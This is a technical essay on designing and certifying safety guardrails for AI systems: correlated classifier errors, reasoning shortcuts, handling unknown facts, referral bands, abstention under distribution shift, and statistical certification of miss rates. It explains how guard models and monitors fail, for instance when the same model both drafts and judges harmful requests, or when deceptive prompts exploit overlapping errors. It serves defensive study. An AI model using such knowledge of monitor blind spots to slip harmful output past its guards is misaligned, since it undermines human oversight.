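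Correlated errors between classifiers are more dangerous than correlations between the facts they check. Suppose the refund shop's identity classifier accepts 5% of impostors and its fraud classifier misses 20% of them. An impostor gets the money only if both classifiers are wrong. If their errors are independent, that happens to 1% of impostors. If every impostor who passes the identity check also passes the fraud check, it happens to 5%, the same as with no fraud check.

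Honest customers benefit slightly from the same overlap in errors. If the identity check rejects 4% of them and the fraud check flags 3%, the rule wrongly blocks 6.9% when the errors are independent and 4% when they overlap completely. Shared errors therefore make a bad outcome more likely when it requires several mistakes at once, and less likely when one mistake is enough.

When one model supplies every predicate, a single misreading of a prompt can distort all the scores. In PL-Guard, Phi-3 both writes the draft and scores the predicates. The drafts that most need checking are those in which Phi-3 failed to recognise a harmful request, but PL-Guard relies on Phi-3 again to judge whether the request was harmful. Without a guardrail, Phi-3 gave harmful help on 22% of the unsafe prompts. Suppose it misses 10% of all harmful requests when it scores them. If all those misses fell within the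 22%, the guardrail would fail on 45% of the cases in which it was needed. The overlap on XSTest must have been much smaller, since PL-Guard left only one case of harmful help, but other prompts, especially ones written to deceive the model, could produce more overlap.

### A driving guard that relies on the driver's perception

*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, August 2026) describes a guard for self-driving cars that has the same problem. A trained network proposes a steering and speed command. Before the command reaches the car, five rules set limits on it, covering obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and sharp turns at speed. If the command breaks a limit, the guard substitutes the closest command that breaks none. Most of the limits come from simple physics. A car that brakes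 at rate $a$ can stop before a hazard at distance $d$ if its speed is at most $\sqrt{2ad}$, which is about 14 metres per second for a braking rate of 5 m/s² and a hazard 20 metres away.

The guard gets its detected objects, its map and the planned path from the same pass through the network that produced the command. If the network misses a pedestrian, its command won't slow the vehicle, and neither will the pedestrian rule. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues state that the corrections are safe only if perception reports the hazard correctly.

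Radar makes the obstacle check less dependent on the network, because it can detect a solid object without recognising what it is. In one simulated scene, the network treated a painted wall as open road and accelerated towards it, and the guard intervened. The radar check still depends partly on the network, because the rule ignores any obstacle that is not close to the network's planned path.

In simulated tests with unfamiliar objects and layouts, the car completed 81.3% of routes cleanly, up from 70.7%. The share of routes with a pedestrian collision fell from 6.3% to 3.0%, but the share on which the car drove too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%. These are good results for a guard that needed no retraining, though nearly half the pedestrian collisions remained. The group did not test the guard without radar, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from that more independent sensor.

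### Repeated checks

A driving guard checks the scene many times a second, but repeated checks help little if they all make the same mistake. If a guard misses a pedestrian in 10% of checks and the misses are independent, it will miss her five times in a row only once in 100,000. If it misses her because she is wearing dark clothes at night, it may miss her every time, and the chance of five misses in a row stays close to 10%. Uber's software repeated its mistake in this way for about four seconds before the Tempe crash.

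False alarms add up over time the same way weak violations do under OR. A guardrail that wrongly blocks 1% of an AI agent's harmless actions will interrupt about 39% of harmless 50-action tasks if the errors are independent, but possibly as few as 1% if the same feature of a task triggers every false alarm. The error rate per action is therefore not enough to estimate the error rate per task.

The guard described by Patiño Idarraga and colleagues keeps a confirmed obstacle in memory for a short time after it disappears from view. This helps with intermittent detections, but not with an obstacle the guard has never detected.

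### Correct rules with wrong predicates

Errors can also become linked during training. NEUPRO, the system in *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control*, can learn its predicates using only labels for whole rules. It multiplies predicate scores to compute AND, and nothing in the training ensures that each predicate detects what its name describes.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, analyse this failure, which they call a reasoning shortcut. Their example is a car with the rule

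`Pedestrian OR RedLight => Stop`

A network can learn to assert RedLight whenever it sees a pedestrian. The car still stops whenever it should, so the training labels don't reveal the error. If engineers reuse the predicates in an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency, it will treat pedestrians as red lights and drive at them.

Marconato and colleagues give a formula for counting the possible shortcuts, which can be applied here. The car can face a pedestrian, a red light, both, or neither. Assume that the network can tell these four situations apart and always treats the same situation in the same way. When neither is present, both predicates must be false, because the car has to go. In each of the other three situations, any of three combinations of predicates makes the car stop. There are therefore $3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$ ways to satisfy every label, and only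 one is correct. More training data of the same kind does not rule out any of the other 26.

Training on a second rule that uses the same predicates can help a lot. Suppose the network must also learn the ambulance's rule, to stop in an emergency only for pedestrians, and sees all four situations under both rules. It must then get Pedestrian right in every situation. It can still get RedLight wrong in the two situations with a pedestrian, so $2 \times 2 = 4$ assignments of the predicates fit both rules, and three of them are wrong.

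Shortcuts often come from symmetries in the rules. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) gives the example of a network that reads two digits and learns only that they must add up to 3. It can read every 1 as a 2 and every 2 as a 1 without getting the sum wrong. NEUPRO softens the logic so that it can train through the rules, but according to *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023), softening usually preserves the wrong solutions along with the right one.

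NEUPRO's predicates may still be accurate. Its developers checked eight of them directly and found them more accurate than two general vision-language models. The predicates also worked with new objects and in new tasks, where shortcuts often fail. But the direct check used only five images per predicate, and a predicate that was right on all five could still be wrong on nearly half of all images, at the 95% confidence level. NEUPRO's dataset includes labels for individual predicates, so a larger check should be feasible.

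A shortcut is a particular problem for a guardrail, because the main attraction of explicit rules is that people can read them, edit them and prove things about them. With the shortcut above, the car's log would give a red light as the reason for stopping when there was only a pedestrian. A proof that the car always stops when Pedestrian is true would be valid, but it wouldn't show that the car stops for real pedestrians. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) reviews the remedies, which include training on several rules and labelling some of the predicates directly. It concludes that nobody has yet found an effective remedy that avoids substantial labelling, which training on whole rules was supposed to make unnecessary.

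## What a rule should do with an uncertain fact

Suppose the fraud classifier in the refund guardrail gives a customer a score of 0.29, just under its threshold of 0.30. The guardrail doesn't assert `FraudSuspected`, so the rule treats `NOT FraudSuspected` as true and may release the money. But a score of 0.29 is hardly evidence that the customer is honest. A rule with one threshold per predicate can't represent a fact as unknown.

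### Unknown is different from false

Logic programmers have long distinguished between "not shown to be true" and "shown to be false". *A Parameterised Hierarchy of Argumentation Semantics for Extended Logic Programming* uses the example of a school bus at a railway crossing. In the notation of PL-Guard's rules, a dangerous version is

`cross :- not train`

which lets the bus cross whenever the program can't prove that a train is coming. A safer version is

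`cross :- -train`

where `-train` holds only if the program can prove that no train is coming. The two rules differ when the program has no information, and *Modeling and Reasoning in Event Calculus using Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (2021) points out that this may mean only that a sensor has failed. The Patriot's criteria resembled the dangerous version, since they counted the Tornado's silence as a sign of an enemy.

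*On Strong and Default Negation in Logic Program Updates (Extended Version)* (2014) gives a rule for the case in which the program can prove neither:

`listen :- not train, not -train`

When a rule has several conditions, the guardrail needs a way to evaluate it even if one of them is unknown. The logician Stephen Kleene introduced the simplest truth tables for this in 1938. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Valued Logic*, he wanted to reason about computations that may never produce an output.

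| A | B | A AND B | A OR B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| true | true | true | true |
| true | unknown | unknown | true |
| true | false | false | true |
| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| unknown | false | false | unknown |
| false | false | false | false |

The order of A and B makes no difference. NOT swaps true and false and leaves unknown as it is. If true is 1, unknown is ½ and false is 0, then AND takes the smaller value, OR takes the larger, and NOT subtracts the value from 1. The ½ is a label, not a probability of 0.5.

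An unknown fact is worth investigating only when it could change the outcome. When FraudSuspected is unknown in the refund rule, `IdentityMatched AND NOT FraudSuspected AND AmountWithinLimit`, the result depends on the other two predicates. If both are true, the rule is unknown. If the customer asks for 500 dollars and the limit is 200, the rule is false, and the shop can refuse without investigating fraud.

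Kleene's tables sometimes return "unknown" when the known facts already settle the answer. For example, the ethical governor's simplified condition for permitting an attack is $D \land \lnot(D \land L)$, where $D$ is TargetDiscriminated and $L$ is the landmark predicate. If $D$ is unknown and $L$ is true, then $D \land L$ is unknown, so its negation and the whole formula are unknown too. But the equivalent formula $D \land \lnot L$ is false, because the robot is not allowed to fire near a landmark, whatever the target is.

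This happens because $D$ appears twice in the longer formula with opposite polarities. It can't happen in the refund rule, where each predicate appears once. For such a rule, an engineer can get the three-valued answer from an ordinary two-valued engine by running it twice, first with every unknown fact set to the value that favours permission and then with each set to the value that favours blocking. If the two runs agree, the unknown facts don't affect the result.

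### What a default of false does

Many systems replace "unknown" with "false". The effect depends on whether the rule negates the fact, as this table shows for the refund rule and the shop's account-freezing rule, `FraudSuspected AND RepeatedClaims`.

| Unknown predicate | Action | If the default is false | If the default is true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IdentityMatched | pay a refund | blocks the refund | may permit it |
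| FraudSuspected | pay a refund | may permit it | blocks the refund |
| FraudSuspected | freeze an account | blocks the freeze | may permit it |

The same default for a predicate is safe in one rule and unsafe in another, so a programmer who sets it once, where the predicate is defined, can't make it safe for both. The ethical governor's default for TargetDiscriminated is safe because the robot doesn't attack a target whose certainty is below the threshold. The same default for TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark would let the robot fire at targets that might be next to a cemetery.

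A designer can instead leave an uncertain fact as "unknown" and block the action whenever the whole rule evaluates to unknown. This prevents the system from wrongly allowing an action because a fact is missing, but it can block nearly everything, as ClinGuard's bench test showed.

### The referral band

Besides permitting or blocking, a rule can usually refer a case to someone or something that can decide it better. The idea goes back to C. K. Chow's work on character recognition in the 1950s, and Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for declining to classify doubtful cases. The comparison that gave the single threshold earlier also gives a version of this rule for when some errors are worse than others.

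As before, $p$ is the probability that a request is harmful, and $C_{FN}$ and $C_{FP}$ are the costs of a miss and a false block. Let $C_R$ be the cost of a referral. Assume for now that the reviewer always decides correctly.

| Action | Average cost |
| --- | --- |
| Release | $p\,C_{FN}$ |
| Block | $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$ |
| Refer | $C_R$ |

Releasing the request is at least as good as referring it when $p\,C_{FN} \le C_R$, and blocking it is at least as good when $(1-p)\,C_{FP} \le C_R$. The guardrail should therefore

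$$\text{release if } p \le \frac{C_R}{C_{FN}}, \qquad \text{block if } p \ge 1 - \frac{C_R}{C_{FP}}, \qquad \text{and refer in between.}$$

With losses of 50 for a miss, 1 for a false block and 0.2 for a referral, the referral band runs from 0.004 to 0.8. If the loss for a referral were above about 0.98, there would be no band, and the guardrail should use a single threshold of 1/51. When the loss is 1 for both kinds of error and $c$ for a referral, the band runs from $c$ to $1-c$. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives Chow's rule in this form.

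Here is what the band does to 10,000 requests with calibrated scores:

| Requests | Risk of harm | Single threshold | Loss | With referral | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000 | 0.001 | release | 400 | release | 400 |
| 1,500 | 0.02 | block | 1,470 | refer | 300 |
| 400 | 0.10 | block | 360 | refer | 80 |
| 100 | 0.90 | block | 10 | block | 10 |
| 10,000 | | | 2,240 | | 790 |

Referral cuts the total loss by almost two-thirds, but somebody has to review 1,900 requests. Nearly all the reduction comes from harmless requests that the single threshold would have blocked.

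As with a single threshold, the scores need to be accurate only near the limits. However, accuracy near 0.004 is hard to check because only about four in 1,000 requests with that risk are harmful. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) argues that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate reject threshold for each class. In practice, that means starting with the two calculated limits and adjusting each one on labelled cases.

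### Confident errors stay outside the band

The main objection to abstention is that the guardrail decides whether to abstain using the same score that may be wrong. If the classifier gives a harmful request a score of 0.001, the guardrail releases it and no reviewer sees it. Abstention therefore misses confident errors, and classifiers make many of these under distribution shift.

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) published an early study of the problem in language models, *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. They trained BERT to answer questions from one dataset, then tested it on an even mixture of that dataset and an unfamiliar one. The model could decline to answer. They measured its coverage, the share of questions it answered, when its answers had to be right 80% or 90% of the time.

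| Signal for declining | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's own probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| A second model, trained on familiar questions | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| A second model, also trained on another unfamiliar dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ordering of right and wrong answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The second model, which was small and simple, used the lengths of the passage and the answer and BERT's five highest probabilities to predict whether BERT's answer was right. It helped, especially when it had been trained on some unfamiliar questions, even though they were of a different kind from those in the test. But at 90% accuracy, even the best version in the table answered fewer than half as many questions as a perfect ordering would have allowed.

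BERT is an old model, but newer work finds the same weakness. Rabanser and Papernot measured how far image classifiers fall short of a perfect ordering at each level of coverage, the share of cases decided. A perfect ordering ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, so a classifier that is right 80% of the time could decide 80% of cases without an error. The shortfall grew as they distorted the photographs more heavily, and the shift to a new hospital system also contributed to it on tissue slides.

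In the satellite experiments, Lehmann and colleagues tried referring the 10% of pictures each classifier was least confident about. The gain in accuracy on the rest shrank towards zero as the distortion increased, and for a few encoders it became slightly negative. They conclude that confidence stops being a reliable signal for referral. But the gain shrank partly because the classifiers were making too many errors for a 10% referral to remove. At the third level of cloud, accuracy was down to 34%, and even a perfect choice of which pictures to refer would have raised it only to 38%.

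Their other measure is how far the error rate exceeds that of a perfect ordering, averaged over all levels of coverage. This excess rose from 0.038 on clean pictures to 0.187 at the third level of cloud. Judging by the average accuracies, a random ordering would have an excess of roughly 0.15 on clean pictures and 0.37 at that level of cloud. So ordering by confidence removed about three-quarters of that excess on clean pictures and about half under cloud. Confidence was still useful under cloud for choosing which cases to refer, but a band that referred only a few would have left most of the errors in place.

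A score may also fail to drop when evidence is missing. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that the confidence of Google's Gemini changed only modestly when it was given a third as many frames of each video. A guardrail can handle this problem by checking an exact predicate, such as whether enough frames arrived, and treating the learned predicate as unknown if they didn't.

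Abstention still tends to pick out difficult cases. *SIFT* (2026) describes a detector that judges whether a language model's written reasoning is faithful. The detector abstained on 51% of cases, and did so more often when the reasoning was long, came from another model or involved another language, and when the final answer was wrong. A designer would want this, but it also means that results on the other 49% make the detector look better than it is, because those cases were easier than average.

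### Novelty detectors and disagreement

One reply to the objection is to trigger referral with something other than the classifier's score, such as a novelty detector, which flags inputs unlike those in the training data. Abstaining on such inputs has theoretical support. According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a method that may abstain can guarantee good decisions under arbitrary shift, while a method that must decide every case cannot do so without assumptions about the shift. The drawback is lower coverage, since the method may have to abstain on almost all inputs that resemble nothing in the training data.

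Referring everything unfamiliar can therefore be too cautious. In the experiment by Kamath and colleagues, half the questions were unfamiliar, and the table's coverage for a perfect ordering implies that BERT answered about 60% of all the questions correctly. Even if it got every familiar question right, it must also have answered at least a fifth of the unfamiliar ones correctly. A perfect novelty detector would have rejected those correct answers and kept any wrong answers to familiar questions.

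Combining the classifier's score with a measure of the input's novelty works better. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* cites Heng and Soh (2025), who found that abstention became more robust to distribution shift when they combined a classifier's raw outputs with each input's distance from the training data.

Lehmann and colleagues also suggest looking for shift in the encoder's internal representation, but they did not test whether this improves referral. It may not, because the most overconfident encoders were generally those whose representations changed least. A detector that uses those representations would therefore have the weakest signal for the encoders that most need it.

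Disagreement between models could also serve as a trigger. Kamath and colleagues ran BERT 30 times on each question with random parts of the network switched off. When they used the variation between runs as the signal, coverage at 80% accuracy was only 24.5%, about half of what BERT's ordinary probability achieved. Using the average of the 30 probabilities instead raised coverage to 57.5%. Variation doesn't measure how high the probabilities are, so an answer given a probability of 0.4 in all 30 runs seems as certain as one given 0.99 in all 30.

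Averaging also worked well for Rabanser and Papernot, who trained five networks separately. Of the methods they compared on ordinary photographs, it came closest to a perfect ordering, because averaging changes which cases look doubtful. It worked less well on the satellite pictures, where Lehmann and colleagues trained five final classifiers on top of the same encoder. The average was somewhat better calibrated than a single classifier at the third level of cloud, but for one encoder it was worse at the fifth. If the encoder misrepresents a cloudy picture, all five classifiers receive the same misleading numbers and may give the same wrong answer. Disagreement is most useful between models that have different sensors, training data or encoders, and these cost more to build.

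### UniGuard and a threshold that travels

Referral creates a practical problem even when the ordering is good, because the operator has to choose the band before knowing what the traffic will look like. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) studied this with a small guard model based on Qwen3Guard. They rewrote 1,000 safety cases in several formats, such as a user's prompt, a conversation and the log of an AI agent using tools. During training, they compared the guard's confidence on one version of a case with the average probability it gave to the correct label on other versions. They penalised overconfidence twice as heavily as underconfidence, reasoning that a reviewer can deal with underconfidence.

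They then chose a confidence threshold on held-out cases to maximize F1 while the guard still decided at least 80% of them. They applied that threshold unchanged to three benchmarks with unfamiliar log formats or policies, and did the same for a guard trained without the calibration penalty.

| Benchmark | Decided, with calibration training | F1 on those cases | Decided, without it | F1 on those cases |
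| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ATBench | 73.3% | 75.0 | 34.1% | 87.5 |
| PolicyGuardBench | 78.4% | 67.2 | 41.9% | 79.9 |
| DynaBench | 75.9% | 82.3 | 40.7% | 85.4 |

With calibration training, the guard decided about three-quarters of the cases, close to what the threshold was meant to achieve. Without it, the guard decided only about two-fifths, though its F1 on those cases was higher. An operator who had hired enough reviewers for 20% of the traffic would then have had to send them about 61%. Pham and colleagues reasonably count this as a failure, since a guard that is right but underconfident sends reviewers cases that don't need review.

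The experiment doesn't show that calibration training made the guard better at choosing which cases to refer. The two versions kept different shares of the cases, and the one that kept fewer probably kept easier ones. A fair comparison would set both to the same coverage, as *SIFT* does for its detector. The lower coverage also may not have been a mistake. The formats were new to the guard, and its F1 on all of ATBench was only 66.0, so lower confidence was warranted.

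Referral did not always help the calibrated guard much. On PolicyGuardBench, referring 22% of the cases raised its F1 only from 64.8 to 67.2. An operator would pay to have more than a fifth of the traffic reviewed, and the guard would still make frequent mistakes on the rest.

### Where the referred cases go

*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) observes that most research on abstention treats it as giving no answer, but a decision system that abstains still has to do something. It may fall back on a default or refer the case elsewhere. Whether referral helps depends on what happens to the case next.

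**Human reviewers.** In the example of 10,000 requests, the guardrail refers 1,900 to human reviewers. At two minutes each, that is 63 hours of work, or a full day for eight people. Only 70 of the 1,900 requests are harmful, so a reviewer who approved everything would be right 96% of the time. Axelsson expected people to stop trusting alarms in this setting.

Reviewers may also rely too much on the machine's suggestions, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. The Patriot crew and the officer who described checking Lavender's targets both had the formal role of human reviewer. Neither case shows how often someone reviewing chatbot requests would make mistakes, but a company can measure this by planting requests with known answers in the queue.

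Chow's band is very sensitive to the result. Suppose that reviewers miss a share $m$ of the harmful requests and never block a harmless one. The average cost of a referral becomes $C_R + p\,m\,C_{FN}$, and the limits of the band become

$$\frac{C_R}{(1-m)\,C_{FN}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{C_{FP} - C_R}{C_{FP} + m\,C_{FN}}$$

With the same costs as before and $m = 0.2$, the band shrinks from 0.004–0.8 to 0.005–0.073. If a reviewer misses one harmful request in five and a miss is 50 times as bad as a false block, the guardrail should block a request with a 30% risk of harm without asking the reviewer. Reviewers this fallible are useful mainly for requests that are probably harmless, where they can prevent many false blocks without letting much harm through.

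The guard can refer uncertain cases to a larger model, which can review them immediately and without fatigue. Because these cases are difficult for the guard, the larger model's accuracy on a general benchmark will probably overstate its accuracy on them. The larger model may also make some of the same mistakes as the guard if the two were trained on similar data. The operator needs to measure the larger model's error rates on the referred cases.

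**One response is to gather more evidence.** In the military case, the ethical governor allows manoeuvring for a better look, which serves the same purpose as `listen` at the railway crossing. The shop can ask a customer for a code sent to the phone number on the account. Gathering evidence is often the best response to an unknown fact, because it can replace a doubtful classifier output with something close to an exact check. It helps little if the new evidence has the same flaw as the old.

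A rule can respond to an uncertain fact by taking no action. In Arkin, Ulam and Duncan's *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, the governor suppresses an attack, then notifies the planning system so that it can look for another plan, and warns the operator. Arkin argues that robots can wait because they need not protect themselves (quoted on the blog lemonodor, 2008), but waiting may endanger the troops the robot is supposed to protect. The Patriot crew faced the same difficulty, because holding fire was right for a Tornado but could have been fatal if the target had been a missile.

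### When waiting is also an action

A moving car has no neutral action to fall back on when its software is uncertain. If the software abstains on whether there is a pedestrian ahead, the car keeps going, and if the car brakes hard for every unknown object, it may be hit from behind. The software can safely wait for more evidence, but only for a short time. In the Tempe crash, 3.9 seconds before impact, the Uber car still had about 32 metres more than it needed to stop. At roughly 19 metres per second, it could have waited another 1.7 seconds and still stopped in time.

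Handing over to a person also takes time. *Learning When to Stop* treats abstention as a handover to an expert, which works if the expert is ready, but the operator Uber's design relied on was looking at a phone.

A designer can still use the reasoning behind the referral band by replacing referral with a moderate action. Suppose hitting a pedestrian at full speed does 1,000 units of harm and hitting one after slowing down does 300. Slowing down when no one is there does 1 unit, braking hard when no one is there does 10, and braking hard for a real pedestrian prevents the collision. If $p$ is the probability of a pedestrian being there, the average harm is $1000p$ for driving on, $300p + (1-p)$ for slowing down and $10(1-p)$ for braking hard. The car should slow down when $p$ is between about 0.0014 and 0.029, and brake hard above that. These limits hold only at one distance. As the car gets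 closer, slowing down prevents less of the harm, and the range in which it is the best choice shrinks until only driving on and braking hard are left.

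## Certifying a guardrail from labelled cases

An operator can bound a guardrail's error rate without trusting any classifier's scores by running the guardrail on cases with known answers and counting its mistakes. A certificate is a statistical claim, based on this count, that an error rate is at most some limit $\alpha$. The procedure issues a false certificate with probability at most $\delta$, so a $\delta$ of 0.05 corresponds to 95% confidence.

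### Counting misses

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Freeze the classifiers, the thresholds and the rules.
2. Draw fresh cases at random from the traffic the guardrail will handle, and have people label them.
3. Run the guardrail on the $n$ cases of the relevant kind and count the errors, $k$.
4. Calculate the highest error rate that could plausibly have produced so few errors.

The usual method for the last step is the Clopper-Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. The bound is the rate $u$ that solves

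$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} u^i (1-u)^{n-i} = \delta$$

The left side is the probability of $k$ or fewer errors when the true rate is $u$. If $u$ is at or below $\alpha$, the operator has a certificate.

Suppose the operator wants 95% confidence that a guardrail misses at most 1% of harmful requests. A guardrail that missed exactly 1% would catch all $n$ harmful requests in a test with probability $0.99^n$, which first drops below 0.05 at $n = 299$. So 299 harmful requests with no misses are enough. With one miss the operator needs 473, with two 628, and with three 773.

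All 299 cases have to be harmful requests. If one request in a hundred is harmful, people must label about 30,000 random requests to find that many. Searching with the guardrail's own classifier would be quicker, but it would leave out the harmful requests that the classifier scores low, which are the ones the guardrail misses.

A guardrail that meets the limit can also fail the test. If its true miss rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of catching all 299 harmful requests. At a true miss rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%.

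The bound is often much higher than the observed rate. PL-Guard gave harmful help on one of 200 unsafe prompts, a rate of 0.5%, but the 95% bound is about 2.35%. That bound would apply to an operator's traffic only if the 200 prompts were a random sample of that traffic, which benchmark prompts are not.

### Learn Then Test

Designers usually want to use labelled cases to choose the guardrail's settings as well as to certify it, but certification requires the settings to be fixed before testing. Suppose a designer tries twenty versions of a guardrail, each of which misses slightly more than 1% of harmful requests. Each version has almost a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the results were independent, at least one version would pass about 64% of the time.

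*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice as a test of many hypotheses at once. The designer lists the candidate settings in advance and calculates a p-value for each, which is the probability of seeing so few errors if the true rate were exactly $\alpha$. A correction for multiple tests then keeps the chance of certifying any unsafe candidate at or below $\delta$. The designer may use any candidate that passes, and can use the same data to pick the one that blocks the fewest harmless requests.

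The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides $\delta$ by the number of candidates. Fixed-sequence testing is usually better when the designer knows roughly which settings are safest. It tests the candidates in a fixed order, each at the full $\delta$, and stops at the first failure. In an example with 1,000 harmful requests, a limit of 1% and $\delta = 0.05$, the order starts with the lowest threshold because it flags the most requests.

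| Threshold | Harmful requests missed | p-value | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.00004 | pass |
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.0005 | pass |
| 0.15 | 3 | 0.010 | pass |
| 0.20 | 6 | 0.129 | fail, stop |

The designer can use a threshold of 0.15. A Bonferroni correction for twenty thresholds would require a p-value of 0.0025 or less, and only the thresholds 0.05 and 0.10 would pass.

Fixed-sequence testing needs no correction because it can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe threshold in the order passes. The chance of that is at most 5%, and if that threshold fails, the test stops there. The designer has to choose the order without looking at the labelled cases used for the test. A bad order doesn't make the test invalid, but it may stop the test early.

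A candidate can also be a combination of thresholds, and it may have to meet several limits. For the refund rule, each candidate could be a pair of thresholds for IdentityMatched and FraudSuspected, with one limit on wrong permissions and another on wrong blocks. The pair's p-value is the larger of the p-values for the two limits. Angelopoulos and colleagues used a similar setup with an image classifier and a novelty detector. They limited how often the detector rejected familiar images and how often the classifier's set of possible answers left out the right one. With 8,000 calibration images and $\delta$ at 10%, one version of the procedure broke a limit in 10% of repeated trials, which is about the most the guarantee allows.

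Some guardrails have no threshold because a general-purpose language model answers only "block" or "allow". *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) proposes choosing the system prompt that lets through the most harmless queries among those with a missed-attack rate certified to be below the limit. If a designer rewrites the prompts after seeing which attacks they missed, certifying the rewritten prompts requires a different set of attacks.

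When errors are rare, the choice of statistical bound greatly affects how many labelled cases are needed. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) also tests thresholds from the strictest down and stops at the first failure. One of its bounds adds $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ to the observed error rate. This bound also works for partial errors, such as a form with some fields wrong, but for simple misses it needs far more cases than the exact binomial. Certifying a 1% limit with no observed misses would take 18,445 cases instead of 299.

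### Conformal risk control

A weaker guarantee needs fewer cases. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, limit the average error instead of giving a bound that holds with high confidence. Let $\lambda$ be a setting for which higher values are stricter, $\hat R(\lambda)$ the average loss on $n$ calibration cases, and $B$ the largest possible loss on one case. The method picks the smallest $\lambda$ for which

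$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The second term accounts for the possibility that the next case has the maximum loss. When the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the condition is $(k+1)/(n+1) \le \alpha$. With 1,000 harmful requests and a limit of 1%, the method allows up to nine misses, while fixed-sequence testing allows four. With no misses, 99 requests are enough to meet the same limit.

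Suppose no two requests have the same score and the method sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest of the 1,000 harmful scores, so the guardrail misses nine of those requests. The next harmful request is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. The guardrail misses it only if it lands in one of the lowest ten, which has a chance of $10/1001$, just under 1%. This argument requires the cases to be exchangeable, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains informally as being equally likely to appear in any order.

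The 1% is an average over the calibration samples the designer might have drawn. In this example, about 46% of samples would lead to a threshold that misses more than 1% of harmful requests, and lower miss rates from the other samples keep the average at 1%. With 99 requests and no misses, about 5% of samples would lead to a true miss rate above 3%.

A team that sets its threshold once and keeps it for a year should prefer the high-confidence guarantee, because its results depend on the one sample it drew. If it instead draws new cases and resets the threshold every week, its results over the year will be closer to the average across samples. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) similarly suggests the high-confidence version when a single violation is serious and there are enough calibration cases.

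ConformalGuard's limit on flagged legitimate emails is also guaranteed only on average. Bista and colleagues estimate that with BERT as the classifier and 2% of emails bad, ConformalGuard would prevent 25 needless reviews per 10,000 emails, with a plausible range of 10 to 43.

Conformal risk control also requires that the loss on each case never rise as the setting becomes stricter. Misses by a single predicate meet this condition, but the total of misses and false flags does not. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without the condition, the true average loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever limit the designer chose. They suggest replacing each case's loss with the largest loss it would have at that setting or any stricter one, which restores the guarantee but can make the method very cautious. Applying the same correction to the average loss is less cautious, but *Conformal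 Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that the guarantee is then only asymptotic, holding in the limit of unlimited data. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that a guarantee is still possible if the algorithm is stable, meaning that adding one more case barely changes the result. Learn Then Test doesn't require the loss to fall or stay level as the setting becomes stricter, so it is the safer choice for a rule with several thresholds.

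### Certifying predicates or the whole rule

A designer can certify each predicate separately or certify the rule's final decision. Suppose the refund shop has certified that its identity check accepts at most 5% of impostors and its fraud check misses at most 20% of them. Every impostor who passes the identity check might also pass the fraud check, so the shop can conclude only that the rule pays at most 5% of impostors.

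If the shop instead runs the whole rule on 1,000 impostors and 12 get paid, the 95% upper bound on the rate of paying impostors is about 1.9%. This count reflects any dependence between the two checks, so the shop doesn't have to model it. The shop also needs only one kind of label, whether the customer should have been paid.

The disadvantage is that the certificate applies only to that rule. If the shop removes the fraud check, it has to certify the new rule from scratch, whereas the certificate for the identity check is still valid. However, adding a condition with AND can only reduce the number of people paid, so a certificate on wrong permissions remains valid as long as the policy the rule enforces stays the same. A certificate on wrong blocks doesn't, because the new condition may block people who should be paid.

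The shop can rerun a changed rule on the old labelled cases with little effort, but if its engineers changed the rule because of mistakes they saw in those cases, the cases are no longer independent of the rule. To avoid this, the shop can keep some labelled cases that the engineers never see, or list the likely changes in advance and use Learn Then Test to test them together.

A whole-rule certificate also doesn't show whether the predicates mean what their names suggest. The car that treats every pedestrian as a red light would pass a test of whether it stops when it should. When several of a guardrail's rules share predicates, it makes sense to certify the rule in use and check the individual predicates on a smaller sample.

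### Available Guardrails

Most work on certificates is about whether they are valid. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) study availability, which is how likely a good system is to get a certificate. Their systems act on a prediction only if its score reaches a threshold, and otherwise abstain. The certificate bounds the share of errors among the served cases, which are the ones the system acts on. A certificate for 90% precision bounds that share at 10%.

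Let $e^*$ be the largest number of errors in $n$ served cases that still earns a certificate. If the true error rate is $r$, the availability is the probability of making at most $e^*$ errors:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{e^*} \binom{n}{i} r^i (1-r)^{n-i}$$

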